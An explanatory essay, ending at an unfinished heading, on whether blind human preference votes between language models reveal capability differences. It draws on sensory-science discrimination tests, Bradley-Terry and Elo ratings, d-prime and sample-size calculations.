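# Can human preference judgments detect real capability differences between models?

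## Noticing a difference, preferring an answer and measuring capability

People often compare artificial intelligence models by reading their answers and choosing the one they like better. Companies and researchers collect large numbers of these choices and use them to build leaderboards and train new models. Each choice is a preference judgment, which records what a person liked and cannot be marked against an answer key. Capability is how often a model completes tasks correctly by a standard that does not depend on what anyone likes. Whether preference judgments can detect a difference in capability is a question about people as measuring instruments as much as about models. Food scientists and psychologists studied people in this role long before chatbots existed.

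The question comes up whenever a developer replaces one version of a model with another. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, OpenAI (2026) announced on August 6, 2026 that paying subscribers who had been getting quick replies from GPT-5.5 Instant would now get them from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned for everyday chat. It printed the two models' answers to a cyclist in San Francisco who asks whether they can ride to Ocean Beach after work without getting wet. Both models reply that the rider should stay dry, warn of a headwind and suggest a light wind layer. GPT-5.5 Instant gives a bulleted forecast, with a caveat about coastal mist and a note about rip currents, while GPT-5.6 Sol answers in a few sentences. OpenAI called the shorter answer the stronger one, partly because it "answers the real question first", but the older answer also began with a yes. The answers differ mainly in length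 and layout, and somebody planning a swim afterwards might have wanted the warning about the currents.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported an internal evaluation on financial, medical and legal prompts, in which answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The announcement gave only this relative reduction, not the error rates. If the older model made factual errors in 10 answers out of 100, the new one would do so in about 3. This evaluation measured correctness, whereas the cyclist's two answers differ mainly in style. A subscriber who opened ChatGPT that week and thought the answers were better or worse could have been reacting to a difference in correctness or in style.

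### Four claims about a new version

Somebody who says that a new version "is different" may mean any of these:

1. The outputs differ statistically. Over many answers, some measurable feature has a different frequency or average in the two versions.
2. People can notice the difference. When they do not know which version wrote what, they still tell the two apart more often than guessing would allow.
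3. People prefer one version. Among those who make a choice, clearly more than half choose the same one.
4. One version is more capable. It completes more tasks correctly.

Two versions of a model can differ statistically without anyone noticing. Suppose the old version opens 30% of its answers with "yes" and the new version 31%. Someone who counts 100,000 answers from each will find a gap nearly five times its standard error, which is far too large to be chance, but a reader comparing ten pairs of answers could not detect it. With enough answers to count, almost any retraining will produce some difference of this sort, so showing that two versions differ statistically is easy and not very informative.

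A group of raters can also notice a difference between two models without preferring either one overall. Suppose the new version is warm and encouraging, the old one is brief, and everyone can tell them apart after a single answer. If half of 1,000 raters prefer warmth and half prefer brevity, the vote is 500 to 500. Raters flipping coins to choose between two identical models would give about the same result. The vote is still tied if each rater picks their favoured style only 90% of the time, because the warm version gets 450 votes from those who prefer warmth and 50 from those who prefer brevity.

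That even split depends on who the raters are. If 60% of them like warmth, the warm version's share rises to 58% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), although neither model has changed. Real raters show a similar effect. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models without knowing their names. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, about twice the difference for ethnicity or politics. Participants chose their own topics, however, so some of the gap may come from what older and younger people asked about rather than from what they like.

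A preference can exist without any difference in capability. Most readers might prefer the shorter answer about the bicycle ride, but both models gave the same essential advice, so anyone checking whether the rider stayed dry would score them the same.

Two models that succeed at different rates must produce different outputs somewhere, or their scores would be equal. If a blind vote reliably departs from 50%, people must be perceiving some difference, even if they can't name it, because voters who perceived nothing would split evenly. An even vote doesn't show whether people perceived a difference. Readers also may not notice a difference in capability. For example, if two answers to a legal question are alike in tone and length but one gives the wrong filing deadline, a reader who doesn't know the deadline will think both are good.

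### Collecting paired choices

The best-known collector of preference judgments is Arena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how voting works there. A visitor types a prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled A and B. The visitor can send further messages before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The platform reveals the models' names only after the vote.

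The models' names stay hidden so that their reputations don't influence voters. Arena says in its *FAQ* that it counts only anonymous votes towards its rankings. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena keeps those votes for research. A careful experimenter also randomises which model's answer appears on the left, so that any habit of choosing the left-hand answer cancels out over many votes.

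According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models typically have an equal chance of being chosen for a comparison, except that new and leading models appear more often. Arena reweights the votes so that these extra appearances do not bias the scores, and it lists a model only after collecting at least 1,000 votes.

Participants in Petrova and colleagues' study sent each message to both models at once, continued the conversation for at least three turns, and then gave five verdicts, one overall and four on particular qualities. They declared a tie in about 10% of the overall verdicts but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. So a person may firmly prefer one model overall and still see no difference between the two on the quality that somebody wants to measure. Another verdict covered "core task performance and reasoning", but participants had no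 answer key, so their verdicts were opinions about capability.

The way an analyst treats ties changes the headline number. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 54 choose A, 36 choose B and 10 call it a tie. In a second group of 100, 21 choose A, 14 choose B and 65 call it a tie. If the analyst leaves out the ties, A wins 60% of the choices in both groups, a preference margin of 10 points over an even split. If the analyst counts each tie as half a win for both sides, as Petrova and colleagues do in their scores, A's share is 59% in the first group and 53.5% in the second. Neither method is wrong, but somebody who reads only that "60% preferred A" cannot know that most people in the second group had no preference.

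The "both are bad" button lets voters judge the answers against a standard of their own, not only against each other. In the simple model that Chen and colleagues use, each voter has a threshold for an acceptable answer. The voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls short, and otherwise picks whichever seems better.

### From choices to ratings

With two models, a percentage is enough. With a hundred, many pairs meet only rarely, and analysts need some way to place all the models on one scale. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each competitor a score and assumes that only the gap between two scores matters. If models A and B have scores a and b, then, leaving out ties:

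P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. To fit the model, an analyst finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. When only two models are compared, the gap a − b is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's wins.

Leaderboards usually present the scores on the scale of Elo ratings, familiar from chess. The curve is the same, with different units. If D is A's rating minus B's rating, then:

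P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If one model is rated 100 points above another, people should prefer it in about 64% of comparisons, since 1/(1 + 10^−0.25) is about 0.64. A 10-point gap means about 51.4%, which is too small an advantage to notice from a handful of votes. A 200-point gap means 76%, and a 400-point gap means 91%.

The plain Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for ties. Petrova and colleagues use an extension with three outcomes, with probabilities proportional to exp(η) for A, ν for a tie and exp(−η) for B. η is half the gap a − b, and ν sets how readily people declare a tie. For two evenly matched models, the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν), so a tie rate of 10% corresponds to a ν of about 0.22 and a rate of 65% to about 3.7.

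Only the gaps between these ratings have meaning, so adding 100 points to every model changes no prediction. If every model improved in a way that left the votes between them unchanged, the ratings would not change either. Each model also gets a single number, so the gaps must add up. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, the formula puts A 200 points above C, whether or not people's preferences between A and C match that gap.

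Analysts also attach an interval to each rating. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code Arena uses to turn votes into ratings, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124 and a 95% interval from about 1118 to 1131. The interval narrows as votes come in, whatever the voters' reasons. In the earlier example of an audience in which 60% like warmth, the 58% vote for the warm version corresponds to a gap of about 56 points. A million votes from that audience would make the estimate of the gap very precise but would not show which version gets more tasks right.

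Developers use the same kind of choice to train models, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose between two answers to a prompt, and the developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. The prediction often uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

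### Two kinds of test in sensory science

Food companies face the same problem. If a biscuit maker replaces butter with a cheaper fat, a laboratory can measure the change in the dough, but people may not be able to taste it, and buyers who can may not mind. The change may also affect the biscuit's nutritional value, which people can't judge by tasting.

Sensory science, the study of how people perceive products through their senses, divides its tests into analytical and affective ones. Analytical tests use people as instruments to learn about the product. Some are discrimination tests, such as the triangle test, in which the judge picks the odd sample out of three, and the duo-trio test, in which the judge matches a sample to a reference. These tests have a right answer, so the experimenter can compare the judges' success with what guessing would produce. Others are descriptive tests, in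 which assessors, usually trained ones, rate qualities such as bitterness on a scale. Affective tests measure liking. Typically, a company asks fifty or more ordinary consumers which product they prefer, a question with no right answer.

An Arena vote is an affective test in this sense. Ordinary users say which answer they like, and the platform has no answer key to check their votes against. That suits a company that wants to know what its customers will enjoy. Finding out whether people can tell two versions apart requires a discrimination test, but even a perfect result on that test would not measure capability, just as a taster can spot the new fat every time without learning anything about the biscuit's nutritional value.

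### Three inferences

On November 24, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans of GPT-5.6 were calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. The same day, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported gains in image understanding, instruction following and web research. The two reports are compatible, because people can dislike the manner of a model that follows instructions better. GPT-6.2 may also be worse at the things those fans use it for. Arguments about cases like this tend to rely on three inferences.

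People's failure to tell two models apart does not show that the models are equally capable. People may overlook an error, such as the wrong deadline in a legal answer. A small test may also fail to detect a difference that people can perceive.

The model people prefer is sometimes the more capable one, because people like correct answers when they can recognise them. How often they can recognise them, and how much warmth, length or layout also affect their preferences, depend on the task and the rater.

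With GPT-6.2, nobody disputes that the model changed, because OpenAI announced it. The open question is whether it got worse. When a product keeps its name and users suspect that something behind it is different, their impressions are weaker evidence of a real change. Chen and colleagues point out that a complaint compares what a person receives with what that person expected. A worse model and a higher expectation can therefore produce the same complaint.

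## How triangle, duo-trio and related tests work

Brewers at Carlsberg in Copenhagen were using the triangle test in the 1940s. The American food scientists David Peryam and Venona Swartz published the duo-trio test in 1950. Standards organisations now specify both procedures in detail, including the codes on the cups. ISO's *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Triangle test* (2021) extended the triangle test beyond food and drink. The test also works for text, with some changes.

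### Five tests

In this table, A and B stand for the two products.

| Test | What the judge receives | The question | Orders to balance | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Two samples of one product and one of the other | Which is the odd one? | ABB, AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB | 1 in 3 |
| Duo-trio | A labelled reference and one sample of each product | Which matches the reference? | Reference A, then AB or BA; reference B, then AB or BA | 1 in 2 |
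| 2-AFC | One sample of each product | Which has more of a named quality? | AB, BA | 1 in 2 |
| Same-different | A matched or an unmatched pair | Are these the same or different? | AA, BB, AB, BA | No fixed rate |
| Tetrad | Two samples of each product | Which two groups of two do they form? | AABB, BBAA, ABAB, BABA, ABBA, BAAB | 1 in 3 |

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Triangle Test* (2018) is the American standard for the triangle test. Each judge receives three samples labeled with random three-digit codes, is told that two are alike and one is different, and picks the odd one. Judges work separately and can usually retaste the samples. The experimenter uses the six possible orders equally often, so the odd sample appears in each position equally often. A judge who always picks the middle sample when unsure will therefore be right one time in three, the same as by guessing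 at random.

Judges are not allowed to answer "no difference". People vary in how sure they need to be before they say they notice something, so if judges could decline to choose, the results would reflect their caution as well as their perception. A judge who notices nothing has to guess, and the experimenter accounts for the guesses afterwards.

In a duo-trio test, the judge tries a reference sample, then decides which of two coded samples matches it. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Duo-Trio Test* (2018) describes two versions. If the products are equally familiar, each serves as the reference for half the judges. If the judges already know one product, such as the current recipe, it can be the reference for everyone. The second version suits a model update, because subscribers may have months of experience with the old model. ASTM considers the duo-trio test easier for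 judges than the triangle test but statistically less efficient.

A positive result on either test shows that people perceive some difference, but not what the difference is. The 2-AFC test asks about one quality, such as sweetness, which the experimenter chooses beforehand. Christensen calls such tests directional in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*. They suit an experimenter who already suspects that a new version is, say, more formal, but they can miss a change the experimenter didn't ask about.

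The same-different test has no fixed guessing rate because a judge can favour one of the two answers. Somebody who calls nearly every pair different will be right about most unmatched pairs and wrong about most matched ones. The experimenter therefore compares two proportions defined in ASTM (2005): the share of people who would answer "different" to a matched pair and the share who would say so of an unmatched pair. Only a gap between the two is evidence that people can tell the products apart.

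Four samples can be split into two pairs in three ways, only one of which is correct, so the tetrad test has a guessing rate of one in three. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Tetrad Test* (2024) requires the instruction "Group the four samples into two groups of two based on similarity". It rules out asking for the two most similar samples, because a judge could then pick one close pair without considering the other two samples.

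### A triangle test with 60 judges

Suppose 60 judges each take one triangle test. If none of them can tell the products apart, each has a one-in-three chance of being right, and the experimenter should expect about 20 correct answers. Luck will often produce 22 or 23. The probability of exactly x correct answers comes from the binomial formula:

P(X = x) = [60! / (x! (60 − x)!)] × (1/3)^x × (2/3)^(60 − x)

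Adding these probabilities for every x from 26 to 60 gives 0.068, and starting from 27 gives 0.040. An experimenter who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm therefore needs at least 27 correct answers. In a duo-trio test with 60 judges, guessing would produce about 30 correct answers, and the experimenter needs at least 37.

Smaller panels need a higher success rate to reach significance. In the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Practical example of the application of the simple triangular test*, a manufacturer gives an old and a new recipe to 12 judges. Eight of them (67%) find the odd sample, which is just enough for significance at the 5% level. A panel of 60 needs only 27 (45%).

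Twenty-seven correct answers do not mean that 27 people noticed the difference, because some of them guessed. In the simplest model, a share p of the judges notices the difference and everyone else guesses:

share correct = p + (1/3)(1 − p)

If 45% are correct, p is 17.5%. So 10 or 11 of the 60 judges noticed the difference, and 16 or 17 of the rest guessed right. Christensen warns that people almost never divide neatly into those who always notice and those who always guess. Measures such as d-prime avoid this assumption.

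### Independent answers as samples

Unlike two spoonfuls from a well-stirred pot of soup, two answers from a language model usually differ, because the model normally chooses its words partly at random. The experimenter therefore has to send the prompt to one version twice, in separate conversations, and show both answers. If one answer were shown twice instead, the judges would match the identical texts, and all 60 would be right even if both "versions" were the same model. If the two separately generated answers happen to be identical, as one-word answers may be, they can stay in the test, because that is how the model behaves.

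With independent answers, the judge's task is harder than a taster's. Suppose the old version is asked twice for a short story and writes one about a lighthouse keeper and one about a violin. The new version also writes about a lighthouse keeper. A judge who goes by subject will wrongly pick the violin story as the odd one out. To pick correctly, the judge has to notice something that the old version's two stories share and the new version's story lacks, such as ending on a moral.

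ASTM limits the triangle test to homogeneous products and recommends another method if people can often tell two samples of the same product apart. Most prompts don't meet this condition, because the same model's answers vary noticeably. The chance of guessing correctly is still one in three, because if the two versions are the same model, all three answers come from one source. But a failure to find a difference is harder to interpret, because variation among one version's answers may hide a difference between the versions that people could otherwise perceive.

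Putting several answers in each sample reduces that variation. If the old version's answers average 200 words and the new version's 250, with a standard deviation of 50 words in both, a judge who attends only to length would find the odd answer in about 42% of triangles, according to ASTM's conversion table. If each sample is instead a folder of four answers and the judge compares average lengths, the standard deviation of those averages is 25 words and the judge succeeds about 60% of the time. All three folders should contain answers to the same four prompts, because otherwise the judge may pick the folder with the unusual prompts.

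Whole conversations can reveal differences that single answers can't, such as whether a model still follows an instruction ten messages after the user gave it. The user's side should follow a script so that only the model's side varies. Longer samples take more reading, and three folders of four answers already make twelve texts, but reading probably tires judges less than tasting does. Bi and Kuesten (2020), in *Review and development of Thurstonian models for the triangle and duo‐trio methods*, developed versions of both tests that use pairs of samples and are more powerful, and suggest using them for visual inspection, where fatigue is less of a concern.

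Each judge should also receive newly generated answers, preferably to a different prompt. Suppose all 60 judges see the same three answers, and the "new" version is identical to the old one. If one answer happens to be a poem and the other two are prose, everyone will pick the poem. One time in three, the poem will be the answer labelled as new, and all 60 judges will be marked correct. The risk of a false alarm can therefore be as high as 33%, instead of the planned 5%. Having a few people judge many triangles each causes a similar problem, since one person's judgments are not independent of each other, and ASTM recommends against pooling them.

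Random variation complicates the 2-AFC test too. A drink with 8% sugar is always sweeter than one with 7%, but a version that writes longer answers on average will sometimes write the shorter one. The experimenter has to decide beforehand whether the right choice is the longer answer or the answer from the version that usually writes more. If there is an answer key, the named quality can be correctness, and the test then shows whether judges can pick the answer with fewer errors.

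### Products that vary from batch to batch

Makers of pizza and sausages have a similar difficulty, because no two servings are quite alike. Aust and colleagues introduced the degree-of-difference test for such products in 1985. Judges rate how different two samples are instead of looking for the odd one out. *Degree of difference testing* (Pecore, Stoer and colleagues, 2006) describes the standard design, in which the experimenter pairs a reference batch of the existing product with itself, with a second batch of the same product, and with the new product.

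This design can be applied directly to language models. A judge rates how much an answer from the old version differs from an exact copy of itself, from a second answer by the old version, and from an answer by the new version. Ratings of the copy show how readily people report differences that don't exist. Suppose the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, are 0.5 for the copy, 5.0 for two answers from the old version, and 5.2 for answers from different versions. Then nearly all the difference judges see between the versions is ordinary variation between answers from the same version. If answers from different versions were rated 7.0 instead, the new version would clearly differ from the old one.

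The degree-of-difference test suits stories, advice and other open-ended answers better than a triangle of single answers because it measures the ordinary variation directly. But no individual rating is right or wrong, and one judge may give a 5 to the same difference that another rates a 7. Having each judge rate all three kinds of pair helps with this.

In a same-different test of model answers, judges should say whether one model wrote both answers, because if asked whether the answers are the same, they could truthfully say no almost every time. ASTM considers the test unsuitable for variable products such as pizza slices, where differences between servings would lead people to answer "different" even when the recipe is the same.

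### Blinding and giveaways

A discrimination test is invalid if judges can identify the samples from how they are presented. ASTM gives the example of a flavour test in which one sample is warmer because the kitchen prepared it later. It also suggests hiding colour differences with dim light or coloured containers.

A language model's answer may reveal which model wrote it by mentioning the model's name or developer. Speed may also reveal it, since regular users may recognise a version by how long it pauses or how fast its text appears. The experimenter can hide differences in speed by generating all the answers beforehand and displaying each one complete, in the same typeface and window. Both versions should also have the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), tools and length limit, unless the experimenter wants to test those as well.

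Formatting is harder to classify. In OpenAI's example of the cyclist, anyone could have matched answers by their layout. An experimenter who wants to know whether subscribers would notice the update should keep the layout, because subscribers see it. To test whether they would notice a difference in content, the experimenter should show all the answers as plain paragraphs. Running both tests would show how much people's success depends on layout.

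A sham test can uncover unexpected giveaways in how answers are presented. The experimenter takes three answers from one model, treats one as the odd one, and processes it the same way as the new version's answers would be. If 30 of 60 judges pick it out, when about 20 would by guessing, something in the presentation is giving it away.

The experimenter should also save questions about preference for a separate session. ASTM forbids asking judges which sample they prefer after they have picked the odd one or matched one with the reference, because the first choice can bias the second. *Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications* reports this bias among 208 consumers of fermented milk, who tended to prefer the sample they had just matched with the reference.

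### Preferences between identical samples

People often state a preference between two things that are the same. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of samples that were identical, as far as the researchers could ensure. In the main experiments, which used potato chips, only about 30% chose "no preference", regardless of where that option appeared on the form. The rest said they liked one sample better. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, also found false preferences in a majority of consumers, using chips, orange juice and cookies. Asking people how much they liked each sample produced slightly fewer false preferences.

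Much of this seems to come from the test situation. People who agree to take a preference test may feel they are expected to have a preference. Experimenters sometimes keep only the consumers who report no preference between identical samples. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues, 2014) reports that this usually leaves about 20–35% of them. When Xia and colleagues reworded the instructions and questions to reverse the pressure to prefer one sample, 80–90% reported no preference.

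The form of the "no preference" option can also make a large difference. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three such options instead of one, the share of people choosing them rose to as much as 60%. Arena also gives voters two ways of not choosing a winner, so its tie rate is not comparable with that of a site that offers only one.

Experts have changed their advice on whether to offer a "no preference" option. Compusense's *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* reports that in 1998 ASTM had interviewers ask for a choice and accept "no preference" only from people who volunteered it. The 2016 guide recommends printing the option on the ballot.

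A "no preference" option can change a new version's share of the votes, excluding ties, even when the models and the raters' perceptions stay the same. Suppose 20 of 100 raters perceive a difference and prefer the new version, while the other 80 perceive nothing. If everyone has to choose, the 80 split evenly and the new version wins 60 to 40. If 30% of the 80 choose "no preference", the new version wins 48 to 28 with 24 ties, and its share without ties is 63%. If 60% of them do, it wins 36 to 16 with 48 ties, and its share is 69%. Counting each tie as half a win for each version gives 60% in all three cases.

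If the experimenter balances the order of the samples, false preferences between identical samples cancel out across a group, so they shrink the winner's margin but do not create a winner. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (Lam, King and colleagues, 2018), 90 consumers compared classic with lightly salted chips, and fruit drinks containing 8% and 7% sugar, using three procedures. The saltier chips and the sweeter drink won under all three, although many individuals contradicted themselves between procedures. One person's vote between similar products is therefore weak evidence, even when the group's vote is consistent.

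*Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes another use for identical pairs, as a baseline for the real comparison. For example, 200 people judging an identical pair might split 70 to 70, with 60 having no preference. Another 200 people comparing the old and new products might split 90 to 90, with only 20 having no preference. The vote is still even, but "no preference" answers have fallen from 30% to 10%. A chi-squared test comparing the two sets of counts gives 25, far above the 6.0 needed for significance at 5%. So people did perceive a difference, but their tastes were split, as with the warm and the brief chatbot.

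Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, warn that treating such a baseline as exact produces too many false alarms unless it comes from a very large sample, so the test has to allow for uncertainty in both sets of counts. The baseline tie rate also depends on the product, so an experimenter comparing models would have to measure it separately for each kind of prompt.

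For language models, the closest equivalent of an identical pair is two independent answers from one model. People can reasonably prefer one answer, since it may avoid a mistake the other makes, but that preference can't reflect a difference between models. The tie rate on these pairs shows how often people pick a winner when only ordinary variation separates the answers. If people would call a tie on about 10% of them, the equally low tie rate in Petrova and colleagues' overall verdicts is no evidence that participants perceived differences between models. These control pairs can also reveal a habit of voting for the left-hand answer.

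AI judges need a similar check. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, reports a test in which an AI judge graded the same 100 replies four times. The judge rated 57 usable on one pass, and 46, 49 and 52 on the others. The paper treats differences of a few points between models as unresolved.

### Discrimination tests of language models so far

No published study appears to have run a triangle or duo-trio test on two versions of a language model. In the closest research, people try to tell models from humans. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), human interrogators tried to distinguish human text from GPT-4's in one series of studies and from GPT-5's in another. The researchers estimated the interrogators' sensitivity and could predict their choices from linguistic features of the text. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in Finland completed 36 games in which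 they tried to distinguish a person from a language model. Their final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

These are discrimination tests, but two models that are equally hard to tell from a person may be easy to tell from each other, for instance if one writes casually and the other formally.

Other studies compare related models but ask for preferences. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI judges saw two or three answers, some from closely related models, and were asked which was best. The three-answer sets look like triangle tests, but the judges weren't asked to pick the odd one out.

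*Agaram 2.5B* reports a comparison in which one of the developers read replies from two stages of the model's training, without knowing which was which, for 30 prompts. This was the project's only human rating of the model's replies. The comparison would have been a triangle test if each prompt had included a second, independent reply from one of the two stages and the developer had been asked to pick the odd one out. Fifteen correct answers out of 30 would then have been significant at 5%, though only as evidence of what that one reader could notice.

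## Measuring how noticeable a difference is

Success rates in sensory tests depend on the type of test as well as on the samples. A panel that picks the odd sample in 42% of triangle tests may be perceiving the same difference as a panel that picks the sweeter sample in 76% of 2-AFC trials. To compare results across tests, sensory scientists convert success rates to d-prime, a measure from a model the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published in 1927.

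### Thurstone's model

Thurstone assumed that the same thing doesn't always make the same impression. A drink with 8% sugar tastes a little sweeter on one sip than on the next. If a taster could put a number on each impression, the numbers would scatter around an average in a bell-shaped normal curve. A drink with 7% sugar would produce a similar curve around a lower average, and the two curves would overlap. The distance between the averages, in units of the scatter, is d-prime:

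d′ = (average impression of A − average impression of B) / standard deviation of the impressions

If the averages are 6 and 5 and the standard deviation is 1, d-prime is 1. If the standard deviation is 2, d-prime is 0.5, and the same two drinks are harder to tell apart. A d-prime of 0 means the curves coincide.

In a 2-AFC trial, the judge forms one impression of each sample and picks the stronger. The judge is wrong when the noise happens to reverse the order. The difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single impression, so the success rate is:

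2-AFC: P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. In a duo-trio test, the judge picks the sample whose impression is closer to that of the reference. In a triangle test, the judge treats the two closest impressions as the matching pair and picks the third sample. Christensen gives the resulting formulas, in which φ is the height of the normal curve:

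Duo-trio: P(correct) = 1 − Φ(d′/√2) − Φ(d′/√6) + 2Φ(d′/√2)Φ(d′/√6)

Triangle: P(correct) = 2 ∫₀^∞ [Φ(−z√3 + d′√(2/3)) + Φ(−z√3 − d′√(2/3))] φ(z) dz

Each formula is the psychometric function of its test, which converts d-prime into an expected success rate. When d-prime is 0, the formulas give the guessing rates of one half, one half and one third.

| d-prime | 2-AFC | Duo-trio | Triangle | Elo gap, if preference follows the same quality |
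|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 50.1% | 33.4% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 52.2% | 35.6% | 99 |
| 1.0 | 76.0% | 58.2% | 41.8% | 200 |
| 2.0 | 92.1% | 74.7% | 60.5% | 427 |

The last column treats a preference vote as a 2-AFC trial in which everyone picks the answer that seems to have more of a quality they all like, and converts the winning share to Elo points with the Elo formula. Up to a d-prime of about 1, each unit corresponds to roughly 200 Elo points. Two models 20 points apart on a leaderboard would then differ by a d-prime of only 0.1, and judges would find the odd answer in 33.4% of triangles, compared with 33.3% by guessing.

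### Why the odd one is harder to find

Judges who do badly at picking the odd sample out of three often do well when asked which of the same three is strongest. Food researchers called this the paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators, and the Dutch psychologist Jan Frijters resolved it in 1979. His *Obituary* (2022) in *Chemical Senses* explains that the question about strength is easier because judges already know in which direction the odd sample differs.

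Suppose a judge tastes two cups of a weak drink, with perceived strengths of 3 and 5, and one cup of a stronger drink, with a perceived strength of 6. The judge will correctly pick the 6 if asked for the strongest, but will wrongly pick the 3 if asked for the odd one out, because 5 and 6 are closer together. With a d-prime of 1, judges correctly pick the strongest of three samples about 63% of the time but the odd one only 42% of the time, although guessing succeeds one time in three in both tasks.

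Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested this explanation on 18 employees of a poultry research institute. They sniffed sets of three paper strips dipped in a scented chemical and picked the odd, the strongest or the weakest strip on separate occasions. When the set included the highest concentration, they found the odd strip in 57% of trials and the strongest in 78%. Converting the success rates to d-prime removed most of the disagreement. For every tenfold increase in concentration, d-prime rose by 3.9 when people looked for the odd strip and by 3.6 when they looked for the strongest or weakest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, Frijters could have missed a modest discrepancy, but not one as large as the raw percentages suggest. Replacing the normal curve with the logistic curve, which the Elo formula uses, made almost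 no difference.

The choice of test has a large effect on how many trials an experimenter needs. Christensen gives an approximate formula, where p₀ is the guessing rate and p₁ the expected success rate:

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 1.282 set a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test and a 90% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which is the test's statistical power. For a d-prime of 0.5, the formula gives:

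- 109 trials for 2-AFC, where p₁ − p₀ is 0.138
- 3,811 trials for the triangle test, where p₁ − p₀ is 0.0225
- about 4,280 trials for the duo-trio test, where p₁ − p₀ is 0.0223

The triangle test needs 35 times as many trials as 2-AFC. The formula slightly underestimates the number of trials needed. In one of Christensen's examples, it gives 291, and the exact answer is 297.

For a d-prime of 1, the formula gives 28 trials for 2-AFC and 276 for the triangle test. Halving d-prime to 0.5 multiplies the 2-AFC requirement by about 4 and the triangle requirement by about 14. The triangle requirement grows faster because, for small differences, the advantage over guessing is about 0.09 × d′² in the triangle test and about 0.28 × d′ in 2-AFC, so it shrinks faster in the triangle test as d-prime falls.

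The tests differ less in precision when the difference being measured is larger. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2024) gives examples with 100 trials each and a d-prime of about 1, where the standard error of the d-prime estimate is 0.19 with 2-AFC, 0.31 with the triangle test and 0.34 with the duo-trio test.

The triangle test can detect a change that the experimenter didn't think to ask about, but it is a poor way to look for small differences.

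### Thresholds

A threshold, or just noticeable difference, is the difference at which judges reach a chosen success rate, often 75% in 2-AFC. Setting Φ(d′/√2) to 0.75 gives d′/√2 = 0.674, so d′ is 0.95. If people prefer one model 75% of the time, the odds are three to one, and the Elo gap is 400 × log₁₀(3), or 191 points. In a triangle test at the same d′, judges would answer correctly only 41% of the time.

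The choice of 75% is arbitrary. A 60% cutoff would put the threshold at a d-prime of 0.36, or 70 Elo points, and a 90% cutoff would put it at 1.81, or 382 points. Judges still do better than chance on differences below any of these thresholds.

Many nineteenth-century psychologists believed that people could not perceive differences below a certain size. If so, people comparing two stimuli that differed by less than that would be right exactly half the time. Peirce and Jastrow tested this on themselves in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885). One of them rested a finger against a modified post-office scale while the other added and removed a small weight, in an order set by a shuffled pack of cards. The subject said which change had come first and rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that it "seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

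Charles Sanders Peirce gave a confidence of 0 in 706 trials and was right in 62% of them, which would be very unlikely if he had been guessing. In two sets of trials, Joseph Jastrow was right in 70% and 67% of the cases he rated 0, but his results are less reliable because in later sessions he had got into the habit of counting the two orders and answering accordingly. They concluded that there was no fixed threshold, and proposed measuring sensitivity by the difference at which a person errs one time in four, which is the 75% convention.

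A reader who insists that two models seem identical may therefore still choose between them better than chance. This is another reason to make judges choose in a discrimination test, and to be careful with votes that have many ties.

The journal version of *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2025) calls a d-prime from 0.5 to 1.0 a small difference and one from 1.0 to 2.0 a moderate difference. On that scale, a lead of 100 to 200 Elo points is small. These labels come from food testing, though, and describe only what people perceive.

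### Does Weber's law apply to answers?

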